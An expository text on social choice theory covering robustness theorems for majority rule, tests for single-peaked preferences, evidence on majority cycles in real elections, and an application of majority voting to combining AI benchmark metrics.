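To prove the first part, suppose that a rule works well on a domain but majority decision does not. The domain must then contain a Condorcet triple, the orderings x y z, y z x and z x y. Divide the voters into n equal groups, with n chosen to avoid the rule's exceptional shares. By anonymity and neutrality, the result for any pair depends only on how many groups prefer each alternative.

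Suppose that n − 1 groups win against one. Let group 1 rank the alternatives x y z, group 2 y z x, and all the others z x y. Only group 1 prefers x to z, so z ranks above x. Only group 2 prefers y to x, so x ranks above y. By transitivity z ranks above y, although groups 1 and 2 prefer y to z. So n − 2 groups win against two. If group 3 also has the ranking y z x, the same argument shows that n − 3 groups win against three. We can continue until one group wins against n − 1, which contradicts the starting assumption.

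If one group instead wins against n − 1, the same profiles lead to a contradiction in the other direction. The remaining possibility is a tie. Let one group rank the alternatives y z x and all the others x y z. Then x ties with both y and z, but everyone prefers y to z, so the relation is not transitive.

For the second part, suppose a rule differs from majority decision. Then some alternative with a share α < 1/2 of the votes ranks at least as high as its opponent. Consider the following profile.

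| Share of voters | Order |
|---|---|
| α | z y x |
| 1 − 2α | z x y |
| α | x z y |

A share α prefers y to x, so the rule ranks y at least as high as x. A share α also prefers x to z, so the rule ranks x at least as high as z. Transitivity would then put y at least as high as z, but everyone prefers z to y. Majority decision works well on this domain because y never comes first. The full proof needs more steps because a rule may be neutral on one domain but not on another.

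For example, suppose a rule declares a tie unless one alternative has at least two-thirds of the votes. With α equal to 40 per cent, x ties with both y and z, while z is above y. Majority decision gives the order z x y. This rule and the Borda count both work well only if, among any three alternatives, all voters put the same one first, the same one in the middle or the same one last. That condition allows at most two of the six possible orders, whereas majority decision can work well with four.

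Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem is compatible with Maskin's later result that, on the domain x y z, y z x and z x y, the Borda count satisfies IIA and always gives an ordering while majority decision can cycle. The two results define neutrality differently. Under the Borda count on that domain, x needs more than two-thirds of the votes to beat y, but y needs only more than one-third to beat x. Maskin's later condition permits this because the same asymmetry holds when we rename x, y and z in rotation. Dasgupta and Maskin's condition rules it out by requiring the same quota in both directions. Their theorem is therefore convincing only to someone who accepts that stronger condition.

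A rule that copies majority decision except on profiles that contain a Condorcet triple works well on all the same domains, so the theorem also does not show that majority decision is better than every rule that repairs its cycles. The uniqueness result covers only what a rule does where majority decision already works.

A different rule may still work on a particular domain. Suppose that voters may have only the orders x y z and z y x, and that a rule adopts the order with fewer supporters unless the vote is unanimous. This perverse rule satisfies Pareto, anonymity and neutrality, and it gives an ordering whenever the vote is not tied. But if slightly more than half the voters have x y z, a few of them can get their way by reporting z y x. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, exclude such cases by also requiring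 that no group of voters can gain by misreporting and that there is a single winner. Majority decision is then the only rule that meets all the conditions on any domain where some rule meets them. The result still holds if only arbitrarily small groups can coordinate.

The 2008 version of *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* proves the robustness theorem for rules that choose a winner, and shows that the theorem needs all its conditions. The table lists other rules that are at least as robust as majority rule once we drop a condition.

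| Condition dropped | Rival rule |
|---|---|
| Pareto | minority rule, which prefers the alternative with fewer votes |
| Anonymity | dictatorship |
| Neutrality | unanimity rule with an order of precedence |
| IIA | the Borda count or plurality rule |
| A single winner, except at exceptional vote shares | supermajority rules |

A 2000 draft of *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* also weakens anonymity instead of dropping it. Majority decision then shares its robustness with weighted majority rules, which give some voters more votes than others.

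### Unanimity rule with an order of precedence

Institutions often reject neutrality on purpose. Sethuraman and colleagues point out that the United Nations General Assembly decides procedural matters by simple majority but requires a two-thirds majority for substantive ones. Dasgupta and Maskin cite the American constitution, whose amendment rules protect the existing text. They therefore ask which rule is most robust if we replace neutrality with IIA alone.

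Their answer is the unanimity rule with an order of precedence. We first fix a strict order of the alternatives. The earlier of any two alternatives wins unless every voter prefers the later one. A committee can apply the rule by taking the first alternative as the status quo and comparing the status quo with each of the others in turn, replacing it only when every voter prefers the other alternative. With finitely many voters, this is the fixed-ballot rule in which all n − 1 fixed ballots are the order of precedence.

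If the order of precedence is x y z, the unanimity rule gives an ordering on every profile unless the domain contains both y z x and z x y. The domain can therefore include up to five of the six orders of any three alternatives. For example, voters with the orders x z y, z y x and y x z produce a majority cycle, but they are not unanimous about any pair, so the unanimity rule returns x y z.

Dasgupta and Maskin's second theorem covers rules that satisfy Pareto, anonymity, IIA and exact transitivity on some domains. The rules must also break ties consistently, meaning that the results for equally split pairs must fit together in one ordering. For each such rule, the unanimity rule with some order of precedence meets the conditions on every domain where that rule does. If the two rules differ on a domain where the unanimity rule meets the conditions, the unanimity rule also meets them on some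 domain where the other rule does not.

The proof of the first claim uses an equal split. We choose an order of precedence that agrees with the other rule's tie-breaking, say x y z. If the domain contained both y z x and z x y, we could give each order to half the voters. They would tie on x against y and on y against z, so the tie-breaking would put x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z. But everyone would prefer z to x. So the other rule cannot always yield an ordering on a domain that contains both orders, and these are the only domains on which the unanimity rule fails.

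This argument depends on requiring transitivity even at exact ties, an assumption the theorem about majority decision did not need. The difference matters on the domain that contains only the orders y z x and z x y. With the precedence x y z, the unanimity rule produces a cycle on every profile in which both orders occur, while majority decision violates transitivity only when the voters split exactly in half.

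## How often real rankings have the required structure

Majority decision gives an ordering when the voters' rankings have a suitable structure, so its usefulness depends on how often actual rankings have one. We can check whether rankings are single-peaked by looking for an axis that fits every ballot.

### How to test for an axis

Suppose every voter has a strict order. On any axis that fits them all, an alternative that some voter ranks last must be at one of the ends. So if voters rank more than two different alternatives last, no axis fits them all. Otherwise, we place the last-ranked alternatives at the ends, remove them from every ballot, and repeat with the rest, working inwards.

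After both ends are filled, we also have to check each alternative against those already placed. Let l and r be the innermost alternatives placed so far on the left and right, and let x be last among the remaining alternatives on some ballot. Suppose a voter prefers both l and another remaining alternative, y, to x, and prefers x to r. Then x must go next to r, because if it went next to l, it would lie between two alternatives that this voter prefers to it, l and y. If another ballot forces x to go next to l, or if two alternatives both have to go in the same place, there is no axis.

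Elkind and colleagues run this procedure on three voters with the orders e d b c a, e d c b a and d e c a b.

| Round | Remaining ballots | Ranked last | Axis so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e d b c a; e d c b a; d e c a b | a and b | a … b |
| 2 | e d c; e d c; d e c | c | a c … b |
| 3 | e d; e d; d e | d and e | a c d e b or a c e d b |

In round 2, c must go next to a because the first voter prefers both e and b to c, so c cannot lie between them. In round 3, d and e can go in either order because every voter ranks both above all the alternatives already placed. The profile therefore fits two axes, not counting mirror images, so finding an axis does not prove that the voters think in terms of it.

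With m alternatives and n voters, the running time is proportional to mn, the total number of entries on the ballots. The fastest known test for value restriction takes time proportional to m³n.

Haeringer and Ballester's *A Characterization of Single-Peaked Preferences* gives the forbidden-pattern test mentioned earlier. A profile of strict orders has no axis exactly when three alternatives each come last among the three on some ballot, or when two voters rank three alternatives in opposite orders but both prefer a fourth to the middle one. Two or three voters and at most four alternatives are therefore always enough to prove that a profile has no axis. The orders w x y z and w z y x contain the four-alternative pattern. The procedure also rejects them, because it puts x and z at the ends, and the first voter's ballot then forces y next to z, but the second voter's forces it next to x.

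### Exact fits and near fits

Because so few ballots can rule out an axis, the rankings of a large electorate are almost never single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contained no single-peaked profile of strict orders when Mattei and Walsh described it in 2017.

When no axis fits every voter in a profile, we can measure how close the profile comes by the largest share of voters whose orders fit a common axis. If we know the axis, we only have to count the voters who fit it, but finding the best axis is NP-complete. Finding the smallest number of alternatives to delete so that the rest fit an axis is easier, and takes time proportional to at most m³n.

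With three alternatives, there are only three axes to try, one for each possible middle alternative. The voters who don't fit an axis are those who rank its middle alternative last, so the best axis has the alternative with the fewest last places in the middle. At least one alternative comes last for no more than a third of the voters, so at least two-thirds always fit the best axis. A share of 70 per cent is therefore weak evidence of structure.

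### Evidence from deliberative polls

Discussion might bring preferences closer to a common axis. List, in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, describes single-peakedness as the result of agreement at a "meta-level", meaning that people may disagree about which policy is best but still agree on the dimension along which the policies differ.

Deliberative polls offer a way to test this. The organizers survey a sample of citizens, give them briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issue and question experts, and survey them again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) compared participants' preferences before and after such events and found that the preferences moved closer to single-peakedness. The increase was larger on less salient issues and among people who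 seemed to have deliberated more effectively. It was not merely a by-product of people coming to agree about the policies.

The difference between issues makes sense if people have settled how they think about a prominent issue before they arrive. But comparing the same people before and after an event cannot by itself separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials. Rankings can also move closer to fitting an axis without all of them fitting it.

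Critics also object that requiring people to agree on one dimension leaves little room for pluralism. A group choosing an industrial policy may care about growth, employment and the environment. The political theorist David Miller argued that rankings fail to be single-peaked because they combine several such issues, and proposed that people rank the policies on each issue separately.

List proves that the difficulty remains even if the rankings on each issue are single-peaked. If a rule combines them all into one social ordering and satisfies versions of weak Pareto and IIA, then one issue must dominate, meaning that whenever everyone prefers x to y on that issue, so does society, whatever they think on the others. For example, the group could use majority decision on growth and turn to employment only to break ties. That is reasonable if everyone agrees that growth matters most, but people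 often disagree about priorities more than about the policies' effects.

### Majority cycles in real votes

Rankings that are not single-peaked do not always produce a cycle, so we also need to count cycles directly. The table lists several counts.

| Data | Size | Share with a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three-candidate contests extracted from 84 ranked-ballot elections of the Electoral Reform Society | 883 contests, 350 to 1,957 voters each | 0.7% |
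| Three-candidate contests based on American National Election Studies surveys, 1970–2004 | 759 to 2,521 respondents each | 0.4% |
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States, 2004–2022 | 189 elections | 0.5% |
| Elections covered by 37 separate studies | 265 elections | 9.4% |

The last figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. The survey figures come from people's ratings of politicians, not from votes.

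*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports one cycle among 189 elections, in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. Majorities preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab. A 2022 school director election in Oakland, California, also produced a cycle. One of its three pairwise results was 11,370 votes to 11,322, so 25 voters could have reversed it by switching their preference between the two candidates.

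Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls. He found cycles in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes, but in 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

These counts have two weaknesses as evidence about orderings. Many voters leave some candidates off their ballots, so the analyst must decide how to count those ballots when comparing pairs that include an omitted candidate. And if a count records only whether some candidate beats all the others, it misses cycles among the rest, which also prevent an ordering. More data are becoming available. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) describes a rapidly growing literature based on ranked ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States.

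### Why cycles are rarer than failures of single-peakedness

One ballot can stop a profile from being single-peaked, but it can change the majority relation only on pairs where the vote is close. Many profiles that aren't single-peaked also meet another sufficient condition for an ordering, such as group-separability, or have opposing ballots that cancel out.

When rankings are random, majority decision often yields an ordering even though no axis fits them. Three voters who each choose one of the six strict orders of three alternatives can produce 216 profiles. In 48 of these, each alternative comes last once, so no axis fits, but only 12 of the 48 produce a cycle. An axis fits only if at least one alternative never comes last, which for n voters has probability 3(2/3)ⁿ − 3(1/3)ⁿ. With 25 voters this is about 0.01 per cent, yet the majority relation is still an ordering about 92 per cent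 of the time.

In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi studied electorates in which only some voters' preferences fit a common axis. He showed that cycles become less likely as the share of such voters grows, so majority decision can work well in practice even when an electorate is not fully single-peaked.

A simple model explains why. Let the axis be a, b, c. Each voter's order is single-peaked on this axis with probability s, in which case the four single-peaked orders are equally likely. Otherwise the order is a c b or c a b, again with equal probability. Three of the four single-peaked orders rank b above a, and neither of the other two orders does, so a voter prefers b to a with probability 3s/4. By symmetry, a voter prefers b to c with the same probability.

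If s is greater than two-thirds, 3s/4 is greater than one half, so in a large electorate b almost certainly beats both a and c. If s is less than two-thirds, b almost certainly loses to both. Either result rules out a cycle. Cycles remain common in large electorates only when s is very close to two-thirds, the value at which all six orders are equally likely. The table gives the chance of a cycle in this model.

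| Probability that a voter fits the axis | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-thirds | 5.6% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 75% | 5.3% | about 3% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 3.0% | below 0.1% | below 0.01% |

Completely random rankings are a poor guide to how often cycles occur in large elections, because even a slight tendency towards a common axis removes most cycles. With more than three alternatives, a voter's ranking that does not fit the whole axis may still fit it for most sets of three.

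However, no share below 100 per cent rules out cycles. Suppose that 49 per cent of voters have the order a b c, 49 per cent have b c a and 2 per cent have c a b. Although 98 per cent of voters fit the axis a, b, c, there is a cycle: a beats b by 51 to 49, b beats c by 98 to 2, and c beats a by 51 to 49. Niemi's result depends on voters not splitting this evenly between two orders, but a legislature with two disciplined parties and a few independents might split that way.

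### Metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI benchmarks. It treats metrics, such as accuracy or speed, as voters and the AI models they rank as alternatives. Majority decision then ranks one model above another if the first does better on more of the metrics.

Their main data come from HELM MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. They used 22 language models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and six metrics. Four of the metrics are variants of accuracy that differ in how strictly an answer must match the correct one. The other two are running time and output length. Combining 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics gave 3,486 settings, each with one profile per subject.

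In 40.9 per cent of the settings, the profiles were single-peaked on all 57 subjects, though the axis could differ between subjects. The majority relation was transitive in 93.65 per cent of all profiles, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings of the same sizes. The random figure is low partly because 16 of the 42 sets contain an even number of metrics, which allows ties.

Tie-breaking also affects how often rankings are single-peaked. When two models had the same score on a metric, Gordienko and colleagues ordered them alphabetically, which can make metrics agree artificially. When they broke ties at random instead, the share of settings that were single-peaked on every subject fell from 40.9 to 30.3 per cent.

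The choice of metrics makes an even larger difference, as the results for sets of three metrics show.

| Metrics | Single-peaked profiles | Transitive majority relation |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics measure almost the same thing, so they give similar rankings. In the middle row, the two accuracy metrics largely outvote the efficiency metric, so the 99.94 per cent is weak evidence that majority decision can reconcile accuracy with efficiency.

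With only one accuracy metric, the rankings conflict. On formal logic, the order is GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by running time; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by output length. These three orders form a Condorcet triple, so majority decision on pairs produces a cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues also tested two collections of datasets for comparing classifiers (programs that sort data into categories). PMLB compares six classifiers on one measure of accuracy and two of robustness, and OpenML compares seven on one measure of accuracy and two of computing time. The HELM MMLU row below covers only accuracy, running time and output length. The sufficient conditions are single-peakedness, group-separability and near-unanimity (no two metrics disagree about more than one pair). The last column gives the chance that one alternative would beat all the others if three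 voters ranked the same number of alternatives at random.

| Benchmark | Profiles | Meet a sufficient condition | Transitive majority relation | One alternative beats all others | Same, for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 | 3,825 | 3,965 (84%) | about 89% |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 (95%) | 80% |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 (76%) | 76% |

On OpenML, majority decision gives a transitive ranking for half the datasets, although only four meet a sufficient condition for transitivity and none is single-peaked. An overall winner is no more common there than among random rankings. On HELM MMLU it is slightly less common, but the gap of five percentage points may not mean much because the same few models appear repeatedly, so the profiles are not independent. On PMLB an overall winner is more common than among random rankings, probably because accuracy and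 robustness are closely related.

Gordienko and colleagues recommend first testing whether a benchmark meets any of the sufficient conditions, and checking the majority relation directly only if it meets none. For a finished table of scores, the direct check is enough, because it shows whether majority decision gives an ordering even when no sufficient condition holds. Knowing that the metrics share an axis is more useful before the scores are known, since it guarantees an ordering for any odd number of metrics that fit the axis.
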